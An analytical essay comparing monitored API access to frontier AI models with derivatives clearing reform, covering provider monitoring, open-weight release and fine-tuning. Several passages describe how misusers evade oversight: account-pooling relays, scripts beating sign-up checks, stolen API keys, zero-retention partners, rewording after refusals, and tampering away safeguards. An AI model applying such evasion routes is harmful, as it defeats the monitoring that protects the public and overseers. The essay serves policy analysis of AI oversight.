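# Monitored API access to frontier AI as a point of oversight, compared with derivatives clearing reform

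## Hosted AI models, open weights and derivatives clearing in outline

With monitored API access, a company keeps an AI model on its own servers and customers use it over a connection that the company can watch and close. The main alternative is to publish the model as a file that anyone may download and run. For frontier models, the most capable of their time, this choice largely determines whether anyone besides the user can detect and stop misuse.

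Governments faced a related choice after the 2008 financial crisis. Banks and their customers had been trading derivatives privately on a vast scale, mostly out of regulators' sight. Reforms routed most standard contracts through a few central institutions called clearing houses. The United States has required clearing for certain contracts since 2013, so there is more than a decade of experience with moving a risky activity into a central channel.

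### One request by two routes

A language model, the kind of AI system that reads and writes text, consists mostly of its weights, the numbers learned in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than a hundred billion of them. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions to produce a likely next fragment of text. It repeats this until the answer is complete. The arithmetic is the same on any computer, so anyone who has the file of weights can run or alter the model.

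A hosted model is one that people can use only by sending requests to someone else's servers. For example, a tenant who wants help replying to a letter about a rent increase might paste the letter into a provider's app. The app sends her text through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Her request is linked to her account. The provider may screen the text before the model runs and the draft reply afterwards, and it can keep a record of both. The tenant gets her reply but has no access to the model's weights. A letting agency that wanted ten thousand such letters a day would also use the API, with its own software in place of the app.

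An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The tenant, or more likely a relative with a powerful computer, downloads the file from a public website and runs it at home. She types the same request and gets much the same reply, but this time the landlord's letter never leaves the house. The developer has no record of the request, had no chance to refuse it and does not know that she is using the model. If the model's answers do not suit her relative, he can train it further on his own examples, which is called fine-tuning.

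Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, traces the difference to software being both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and pass on a model's weights, and they can also use them. A hosted provider lets people use the model without giving them the weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after release: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. A developer can do none of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded.

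Two OpenAI releases show the loss in practice. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, recall that an April 2025 update to the hosted model GPT-4o proved excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and that OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from a single site. In OpenAI's tests before releasing that model in August 2025, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

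Open weights have advantages, including the tenant's privacy. Toh and Jain want frontier weights kept off the open internet, but they credit open release with adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research, independent auditing and less dependence on a few firms.

Oversight depends more on whether a request passes through a monitored channel than on whether the model is open-weight. A monitored channel is a route on which some accountable party can observe activity and stop it. If the tenant uses an open-weight model on a hosting company's website, that company can see her request and cut her off, even though the developer cannot.

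### One swap, private and cleared

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on a rate, a price or an event. The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, gives a simple example in its review of the market (BIS, 2025). A company borrows $10 million at a floating interest rate and worries that the rate will jump. It therefore agrees an interest rate swap with a bank, under which it pays the bank a fixed rate on $10 million and receives the floating rate on the same sum.

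The swap turns the company's floating-rate loan into a fixed-rate one. Suppose the fixed rate is 4% and the floating rate rises to 6%. The company owes its lender $600,000 a year. Under the swap, it receives $600,000 from the bank and pays $400,000, so its total cost is $400,000. If the floating rate falls to 3%, the company pays $300,000 on the loan and a net $100,000 to the bank, so its total cost is again $400,000.

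The company and the bank never exchange the $10 million. It is the notional amount, the reference sum on which they calculate their payments, and it is usually far larger than the money at risk. (The parties to most currency derivatives do exchange the full sum.) Across the whole market, the notional amount outstanding at the end of 2025 was $844.6 trillion and the market value of those contracts was $22.8 trillion, according to ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), a research note from the industry's trade association. Netting, which offsets gains against losses so that only the difference is owed, reduced the exposure to $3.4 trillion before counting collateral, or about 0.4% of the notional amount.

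Because the company and the bank made their contract privately rather than on an exchange, it is an over-the-counter (OTC) derivative. If it stays between the two of them, it is also an uncleared trade, and each relies on the other to stay solvent. If the bank fails with two years left and the floating rate at 6%, the company loses the $200,000 a year it expected from the swap. A new swap at the current market rate would not replace that income, so the company loses roughly $400,000, less any collateral the bank had handed over.

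In a cleared trade, a clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. One contract turns into two, each with the clearing house, so the bank's failure no longer ends the company's protection. A company of this size would normally clear its trades through a member firm, usually a bank, in an arrangement known as client clearing. The clearing house protects itself by collecting margin (collateral against possible or actual losses) and requiring members to pay into a common default fund.

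### What went wrong in 2008

By 2008 the large dealers had huge numbers of uncleared trades with one another, and no authority could see who owed what to whom. When Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September, it was party to 906,000 derivative transactions, most of them private, with an estimated notional amount of $35 trillion (Metrick, 2019, *The Lehman Brothers Bankruptcy G*). A month earlier the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures those contracts created, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the US panel that investigated the crisis. The insurer AIG had sold protection on mortgage securities without having to set aside reserves, and the government rescued it for fear that its losses would spread to other firms. According to the Bank of Canada (2011), the market's opacity left regulators without the information they needed to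 respond. In 2009 G20 leaders agreed that standardised OTC derivatives should go through clearing houses, and national laws turned this commitment into clearing mandates. The leaders also agreed that firms should report all their OTC trades, cleared or not, to trade repositories, registries that collect the reports for regulators.

### How the two arrangements correspond

| Derivatives | AI | Where the match is loose |
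|---|---|---|
| Trade | Request to a model | A swap can bind two firms for years. A request is over in seconds or hours, though its output may circulate for much longer. |
| Clearing house | Hosted-model provider | The clearing house owes payment on every trade it clears. The provider does not stand behind what its users do. |
| Uncleared trade | Model run locally from open weights | An uncleared trade has two parties, and the rules call for a report of it. A local run may involve one person and leave no record anywhere else. |
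| Trade repository | Provider's log of requests | The repository exists to inform regulators. The log belongs to the provider. |

The mismatch in the second row is the most serious. When a member of a clearing house defaults, the clearing house still has to pay everyone on the other side of that member's trades. It first uses the defaulter's own margin and default fund contribution, then the other members' contributions and its own capital, in an order that varies between clearing houses, as BIS's *Central clearing trends and current issues* explains. When Lehman went bankrupt, its counterparties in centrally cleared contracts were mostly made whole, while many of its OTC derivatives counterparties suffered substantial losses, according to Fleming and Sarkar's *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*.

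An AI provider makes no such promise. If someone uses a hosted model to write convincing letters for a fraud, no fund paid for by the provider's other customers will repay the victims. A court might later hold the provider liable for its own conduct, but that is not a guarantee given in advance.

The losses also differ in kind. On a swap, one side's loss is the other side's gain, and market prices show its size from day to day, so a clearing house can calculate how much margin to demand. Nobody can calculate a deposit in the same way for a user who asks a model about pathogens.

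### Seeing, stopping and bearing losses

Oversight covers several jobs: seeing activity, stopping it, and bearing the losses it causes. The comparison between monitored API access and derivatives clearing goes wrong if these are treated as one.

A trade repository holds reports of swaps, but it cannot block a trade and pays nobody if a bank fails. For the trades it clears, a clearing house knows its members' positions, can turn away firms that do not meet its membership criteria, and covers what a defaulter leaves unpaid. The provider of a hosted model sees requests and can refuse them or close the account, but the losses fall on other people. When someone runs a model at home, monitoring and stopping misuse are left to that person. A developer can try to stop misuse without seeing it by publishing a filter alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who has the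 model can trivially disable such a filter.

These jobs need not belong to one institution. Reporting rules let regulators see trades that do not go through a clearing house. For AI, Shevlane noted that a developer could hand decisions about access to another body, or that governments could regulate those decisions.

Clearing protects derivatives markets partly through margin and shared losses, and hosted AI has no equivalent of either. The fact that clearing made derivatives safer therefore does not by itself show that monitored access will make AI safer. Only the benefits that came from seeing market activity more clearly and being able to stop it can carry over.

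### Four claims about a central channel

The clearing record bears on four claims about sending the use of frontier AI through monitored channels.

1. Visibility: a central channel lets overseers see more. Derivatives offer some support at the outset. BIS finds that higher clearing rates have made interest rate derivatives easier to see into, because clearing houses publish a great deal of data, while less information exists on currency derivatives, which mostly remain uncleared. For AI it matters who does the seeing, since a provider's log informs a regulator only if the regulator can get at it.

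2. Single point of failure: when much activity depends on one institution, its breakdown harms everyone who relies on it. Rahman, in *Over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives, central clearing and financial stability*, a Bank of England article broadly in favour of the reform, concedes that clearing houses concentrate risk within themselves. A clearing house can run out of money to pay its members. An AI provider is more likely to fail its users through an outage, a security breach or a mistake in its safeguards.

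3. Migration: risky activity leaves the channel for places where the rules do not reach. Testing this takes some care, because activity outside the channel may never have been in it. By ISDA's estimate at least 64.9% of interest rate derivatives were cleared at the end of 2025. Most currency derivatives never moved into clearing houses at all, so their absence is no evidence of flight.

4. Better oversight: the people in charge make better decisions because the channel exists. This claim asks more than the one about visibility, since an overseer can see a danger and leave it alone. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed poor transparency for much of what happened in 2008, but it refused to accept that regulators had lacked the means to act: "They had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it."

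## How a hosted-model provider monitors and limits use

A provider that hosts a model can check customers at sign-up, screen each request, study its records afterwards and close accounts. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 that involved nearly all of these steps. Someone asked Claude, the company's family of hosted models, to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for weeks or months. The proposed experiments would have looked for mutations that help the virus spread and evade immunity. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

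### From sign-up to ban

Before a customer can send requests, the provider decides whether to open an account, refuse or ask for more information. It may ask for a phone number, a payment card or proof of identity, and it can see roughly where the connection comes from. These checks turn away some honest people and let in some who lie. The chikungunya researchers worked in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, so the platform they normally used sent its traffic through computers in the United States. In a May 2026 threat report, Google describes a public script built to register premium AI accounts automatically, including getting past the text-message check and the puzzles meant to keep out bots.

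Once the account is open, the provider counts its requests and limits how many it can send in a minute or a day. Requests above this rate limit wait or fail. Because the count measures only volume, a letting agency with ten thousand legitimate letters to write may hit the limit. Someone with a hundred accounts can spread requests across them and stay below the limit on each one. Google found a hacking group with links to China using relay software that pools accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models.

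The provider can automatically screen the text of the request and, later, the draft answer. A classifier, here a model trained to recognise forbidden content, scores the text, and the provider's software blocks anything above a chosen threshold. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked every exchange connected with the chikungunya grant. A lower threshold would stop more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. No threshold separates the two cleanly, because vaccine developers need much of the same information as people who want to make a virus more harmful.

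The model may still refuse a request that passes the screen, because developers train models to refuse some kinds of help. It can base that decision only on the conversation, which the user partly writes. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic who asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist switched to accusations from anonymous sources. When Claude pointed out that a scheme for scoring staff was politically weighted, the propagandist relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and kept the scoring.

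The provider also decides what to record and how long to keep it. A log can include the text of requests and answers, the time, the account and the network address. Keeping logs longer lets investigators follow up on suspicions that arise months later, but it leaves more private material that others could steal or demand. Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store the content of their requests and answers.

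Logs are most useful for finding patterns that no single request reveals. Analysts can compare accounts by payment details, network addresses, timing and repeated text. In influence operations, Anthropic found files of political doctrine that operators had reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Analysts group matching accounts into a cluster that probably belongs to one operator. This method can wrongly group people who share an office network or a popular template, and it can miss an operator whose accounts have little in common.

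Human investigators take over when the automated evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how its investigators work, their leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. They try to establish what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. In the chikungunya case, they noticed that the application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. They followed this up and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

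After an investigation, the provider may clear the user, close accounts, alert others or change its safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays and shared its findings with other AI labs and government authorities. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. A determined person can get around a ban by getting another account. A changed classifier applies to any new account the operator gets on the same service, but it also affects every other customer, so a mistake in it does more damage.

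### Two kinds of control

Checks on use would achieve little if customers could download the model and remove the checks, so Shevlane defined structured access in 2022 as a combination of two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use a system, for what purpose and how. Some are part of the software. For example, a developer who does not want a model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from its training data. Others are procedural, and the same developer could vet customers and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. Controls on modification and reproduction prevent people from escaping these restrictions by altering the system or building their own version of it.

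Each kind of control fails without the other. With open weights, a user can fine-tune away a model's refusals, and if the developer also publishes the training code and data, someone can repeat the training without the safety measures. A model that nobody can copy or alter is still dangerous if its host answers every request. A hosted model can also be copied if thieves break into the servers or a customer trains a new model on its answers, which is why Shevlane counts cybersecurity and query quotas among the controls on reproduction.

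Shevlane thinks withholding only part of a model does not solve the problem. He cites DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users who found substitute code online could use the whole model, and the rest could not use it at all. A host can instead allow some uses and restrict others. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3, an early hosted language model, into those it generally allowed, such as extracting keywords, those it prohibited, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. If a customer promised a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, OpenAI could in theory check this by looking at the prompts.

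Hosting also allows a provider to reverse a decision after release, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Shevlane considers this important because developers are poor at forecasting what people will do with a new system, and because the danger may grow as other technologies appear. Every new request to a hosted service goes to the version the provider is currently running, so a new restriction can reach all customers at once, though the provider cannot recall answers the model has already given.

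### What providers have found

Monitoring has uncovered serious misuse. In the spring of 2026, according to Anthropic, a single French speaker used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. This person also built a search engine to look through stolen records for people linked to a political movement. Another group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations. Two of its operators were undergraduates, and in one month one of their automated workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment that were previously unknown.

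OpenAI has published reports on several covert propaganda campaigns. In October 2026, its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that these updates revealed details of campaigns not previously linked to Russia. In an earlier inquiry, described in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI started with some AI-generated social media posts and found a fake think tank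 with copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index favourable to Russia.

These cases show that an AI company may see an influence operation's planning, drafts and reports to superiors, whereas a social network usually encounters propaganda once it is circulating. Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites, with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency. It closed the account before the sites had attracted much of an audience. Once an operation goes live, however, Anthropic can no longer observe it directly and has to rely on public reporting and data from other companies.

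Google's findings are mostly about hacking. SecurityWeek's summary of its September findings, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), reports that an Iranian-backed group used AI tools including Gemini to find email addresses and write convincing lures in local languages. Google disables the accounts and projects behind such activity when it identifies them. Its latest update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to systems in which several AI agents work on their own. One human instruction may therefore produce thousands of requests for a provider to monitor, most of them routine steps.

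The case studies offer scattered evidence about how long misuse lasts before a provider stops it. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian team, which used one of them to write software for armed drones. That work began in mid-May 2026 and Anthropic's report covers bans through August, so it lasted three and a half months at most. Criminals used one stolen API key for about three weeks, and the French speaker's campaign ran on stolen keys for a month. These figures can't establish a typical time to detection because they include only misuse that was discovered, and slower cases may still be undetected.

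The reports as a whole have the same problem because they include only detected misuse. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so they do not show how common misuse is either. A rise in cases could mean more misuse or better detection. Anthropic also found no misuse of Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, apart from one case of illicit copying. That could be because the safeguards were strong or because misuse was harder to spot.

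Discoveries by outsiders provide a partial check on how much misuse a provider detects. Anthropic found the propagandist in the Central African Republic only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. If outsiders independently found twenty such operations and a provider had already caught fifteen, that would suggest the provider detects roughly three-quarters of operations of that kind.

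### Restricted access for biology and hacking

A company testing its own defences may ask for the same code as an intruder, and a filter that works from the text alone cannot tell them apart. A provider can instead consider who is asking. Shevlane suggested tiered access, with different capabilities for different users. Restricted programmes, often called "trusted access", put this into practice. Typically, a security firm or vaccine laboratory applies with evidence of its identity and purpose. If the provider accepts, it loosens selected blocks for that organisation only.

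Such programmes matter more as the ordinary limits tighten. Anthropic's tests found its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, and its safeguards for them mainly aimed to stop novices from recreating known weapons. The company says it can no longer give that assurance, and it launched Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of biological questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Safeguards on its Mythos model greatly reduce the model's usefulness for harmful hacking. Limits can also be partial. When one researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals, the classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models.

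The looser limits make each approved account more attractive to thieves. Anthropic reports that some groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking criminal operation attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. Vetting also disadvantages people who have good reasons to apply but cannot prove them, such as researchers without an institution.

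### What a provider cannot see

The platform that the chikungunya researchers normally used relied on a zero-retention service to hide its customers' work. Under zero-retention terms, a provider can still screen requests as they arrive, but it has no text to compare or investigate afterwards. After the bans in May, the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partners with such terms. The platform's developers had also arranged for a competitor's model to receive requests that Claude would refuse.

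Resale creates another gap. Many people use a hosted model through a cloud company or another firm's app, and the provider may know only that company. Illicit resellers exploit this. Anthropic found one relay with a dozen customers on which Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, could evade the immune system. In client clearing, a bank similarly sits between the client and the clearing house, but it has to cover whatever its client fails to pay, so it has a strong reason to know the client. An AI reseller usually has no comparable stake in what its customers do.

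Stolen accounts attach activity to the wrong person. An API key works like a password for a customer's software, and whoever uses it appears in the log as that customer. Google describes Android malware that sends the layout of a victim's screen to a Gemini model, which returns instructions for where to tap. Google disabled the associated assets, but the malware's developers had designed it so that they could replace a blocked Gemini key without reinstalling anything. The trade in stolen access is large. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, by Okta, which sells identity security, reports discounts of up to 90% and one victim whose bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone noticed. Average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to SecurityBrief, which points to rising demand, though bans that made working accounts scarcer would also have raised prices.

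Some harmful projects consist of requests that are each harmless on their own. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to look up suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents, apparently to get controlled goods to Russian government and defence customers through third countries. Anthropic said each request seemed "individually mundane". The pattern is even harder to detect when someone divides the work between AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages, as a Chinese influence operator did, so each provider may see only part of the work.

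### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous requests are rare, which limits what even an accurate classifier can do. An example with invented numbers shows the size of the problem. A provider handles 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them are part of an attempt to cause serious harm. Its classifier flags 95% of the dangerous conversations and 0.1% of the harmless ones. That makes 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous is:

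95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of alarms are false, even though the classifier labels 99.9% of all conversations correctly. In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, halving the false-alarm rate nearly doubles this share, while catching the last 5% of dangerous conversations barely changes it.

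At ten minutes per flag, reviewing a day's flags would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. Suppose the provider adds a slower check that examines only flagged conversations, keeps 90% of the dangerous ones and discards 98% of the harmless ones. About 86 dangerous and 200 harmless conversations remain, which six people can review. But the provider now misses 14 or 15 dangerous conversations a day, up from 5. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if the same wording misleads both.

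Heavy users are more likely to trigger a false alarm. With these numbers, an honest customer who holds 1,000 conversations has about a 63% chance of triggering at least one, if the errors are independent. A single flag is therefore poor grounds for closing an account, though it may justify blocking an answer, which usually inconveniences an innocent user only slightly.

### The privacy cost

When a person reviews a false alarm, they read a conversation with nothing wrong in it. In the invented example, without the slower check, staff would read about 10,000 of these a day. A conversation can contain anything, including a medical history, a letter from a landlord or a company's unpublished plans, while a swap report has a fixed set of fields, such as the parties, the dates and the notional amount.

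Investigations also cover much more than the suspicious request. Anthropic learned that one of the Changsha students was interviewing for a job at a security company. It also examined how the drone team used nine linked accounts, which it had to do to conclude that eight were only for ordinary freelance work. Other people may also want the logs a provider keeps, and Anthropic publishes reports every six months on government requests for data.

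Shevlane thought monitoring could respect privacy but left largely open how to do it. Providers can reduce the intrusion by having software read conversations first, removing names, restricting which staff may open a conversation and deleting records sooner, but each of these measures can also remove evidence. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic investigated partly because of the name of a military institute, which might have been hidden if a system had removed names before anyone read the text.

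## What changes when model weights are released

Nearly every control in the chikungunya case depended on requests reaching Anthropic's servers. If the researchers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, nobody would have blocked the grant application, noticed the military institute or closed an account. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of these controls, some of which pass to other companies.

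### Which controls survive

| Control | The developer, after release | A company that hosts the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and bans | None | Can check and ban its own customers |
| Logs | None | Can keep its own |
| Screening of requests and answers | Can publish a filter, which users can switch off | Can screen its own customers' traffic |
| Later fixes | Can publish a new version, which users may ignore | Can move all its customers to the new version |
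| Withdrawal | Can take down its own download page, but copies remain | Can stop offering the model, though other hosts may carry on |
| Refusals learned in training | Last until someone trains them away | The same |
| Dangerous material left out of training | Stays out until someone adds it | The same |

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) identify two further losses in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer can no longer trace a harmful use to a person. It also can't ensure that AI-generated text or images are labelled, because anyone running the model at home can remove the labelling. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

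### Why fine-tuning is cheap

A model's refusals come from training, and anyone with the weights can continue the training. A developer builds a model by starting with random weights and adjusting them slightly, over and over, as the model processes trillions of fragments of text. Fine-tuning applies the same method to a finished model, with far fewer examples.

The computing needed to train or fine-tune a model is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text, so for a given model the cost depends mostly on the amount of text. Suppose a company spends $100 million on computing to train a model on 10 trillion fragments of text, and a user fine-tunes it on 10 million. The user processes a millionth as much text, which costs about $100 at the same rates.

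The actual cost is higher, because the user also has to pay for failed attempts and find machines big enough to hold the model. Finding the machines is a serious obstacle for the largest models. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and needs a cluster of specialised machines. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But a group that removes a model's safeguards can publish the altered version, which others can then use without any training. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

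### How durable built-in safeguards are

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on harmless medical notes, the model may refuse fewer dangerous requests afterwards.

Deliberate tampering works much more reliably. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had hardened. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering, while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. The models had at most 8 billion weights, and a convincing answer from a model that small may still be wrong. The scores show that the tampered models comply with harmful requests, but not that their answers would be useful to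 a criminal.

Developers of defences against tampering have often been too optimistic. Hossain and colleagues note that papers on these defences commonly report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. In tests by outsiders, the best defences last several hundred steps. Methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge have done no better. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can at most hope to make tampering laborious.

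Some models have few effective safeguards to remove. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code or break into a simulated company network. In one attempt out of ten, it completed all 32 steps of the break-in. The best American models got further on average, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions.

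### Filtering the training data

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This has worked fairly well for biology, where several studies from 2025 found that filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons. Tse and colleagues consider it one of the most durable defences for open weights. But Casper and colleagues mention an attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss that proved ineffective, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone pastes into a request.

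Casper and colleagues left open whether filtering could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Moonshot supplied some evidence in October 2026 with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had noticed the model getting better at hacking as its training grew. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises later in training. The company removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained without the cuts.

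Moonshot's test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

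Filtering removed only about a sixth of the model's improvement over K3. The unfiltered version scored 57.2 percentage points higher than K3, and filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, which doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. A likely reason is that breaking software requires much the same understanding of code as writing it, and Moonshot wanted the model to keep that understanding. The company also built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, so it started with a model that could already solve a third of the tasks.

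The result suggests that filtering training data is a poor substitute for monitoring when the dangerous skill is closely tied to a useful one. Even a more effective filter would give every user the same weakened model, whereas a hosted provider can loosen its limits for a security firm and keep them tight for strangers. Filtering also produces no record of how the model is used, so if someone breaks into a hospital's computer systems with a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot will probably learn of it from news reports.

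The 81% score also measures the model as released. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should judge an open-weight model by what it could do after a capable team trained it further, which could be considerably more.

### What hosting companies can see

Few people own machines that can run a model the size of K3.1 Pro. Many use such models through a hosting company, which puts the weights on its servers and sells access. The hosting company sees each request and can screen and log requests and ban users, much as Anthropic does with Claude. A company that only rents out servers can usually see who is paying and how heavily the machines are used, but not the conversations.

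Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face and China's ModelScope know who uploaded a model and how often people download it, and they can take down a version altered for harmful use. They can't see what happens after a download, including whether a copy sits unused on a laptop or serves a million customers. Tse and colleagues also point out that the original conditions of use often get lost when people upload modified copies.

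They regard these companies as the main remaining place for customer checks and monitoring. That makes sense, but hosts provide weaker oversight than a developer that keeps its weights private. If Anthropic bans someone from Claude, that person has to find another way in, such as a reseller or a stolen key. But a customer banned by one K3 host can buy the same model from another host or run it on rented servers. Each host also sees only its own customers, so nobody can notice a pattern spread across several hosts.

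A developer can keep some influence over hosts through its licence. Kimi K3's licence requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to have a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot could use such agreements to require monitoring. They would not cover a group that runs the model for itself, because the licence exempts internal use.

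A host, like the bank in an uncleared swap, knows about its customer's activity. But the swap rules require a report to a trade repository, while the framework by Tse and colleagues is voluntary, and a host that follows it may still tell regulators nothing.

### The case for release

Outsiders can examine open weights without the developer's permission. Some research on how models work inside requires the weights, which an API doesn't provide. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the frontier. Hosted access can limit testing, as in the government test of K3, where the testers ran only a selective set of tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model at the time.

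Open weights also make experiments easier to repeat, because a downloaded file stays the same, while a provider can change or withdraw a hosted model and leave nobody able to check earlier results on it. Most developers keep their training data and code private, though, so others still can't repeat the training. The computer scientist James Landay makes this distinction in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, where he objects to treating "open weight" as a synonym for "open source".

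Privacy is a more practical advantage. A hospital that uses a hosted model has to trust the provider's promises about patient records, and the last section showed how much a provider's investigators may read. If the hospital runs the model on its own computers, the records stay there. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in favour of openness, calls the provider's promises a "parchment guarantee" and the protection from running the model locally a technical one.

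The commentary mainly warns about dependence on a few companies. If only they offer capable models, everyone else has to accept their prices and rules, and may lose access when a company changes its mind. People who have the weights can adapt a model to a profession or to a language its developer neglected. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models. Moonshot adds that open models help organisations find flaws in old software that security experts rarely look at.

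The same freedom also helps people whom a provider would want to stop. An open-weight model would have suited the chikungunya researchers well, since they worked in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. That would have been a real benefit if their purpose was peaceful, but no provider would have been able to ask whether it was.

A commentary in AI Frontiers responds that a model is only one of the things a criminal needs, so others can still intervene. Banks can block payments, software companies can repair flaws, and firms that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests. The commentary therefore argues that frontier models should be open by default, with restrictions only where there is solid evidence of serious risk. This is a good argument against relying on model providers alone, but it also rested on the view that the best models of 2025 gave bad actors only negligible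 advantages. That view is much harder to maintain now that an open-weight model can solve four-fifths of Moonshot's hacking tasks and Anthropic no longer assures the public that its models are far from being able to help sophisticated users with dangerous biology.

### A decision nobody can reverse

A developer can release a model's weights at any time, but it can't recall them afterwards. If it waits a year and finds no new danger, the public has lost a year of the benefits of release. If it releases the model and then discovers a danger, the danger lasts for as long as anyone keeps a copy. This favours waiting when a model's abilities are new and poorly understood, but it matters less for a model that resembles others already in circulation.

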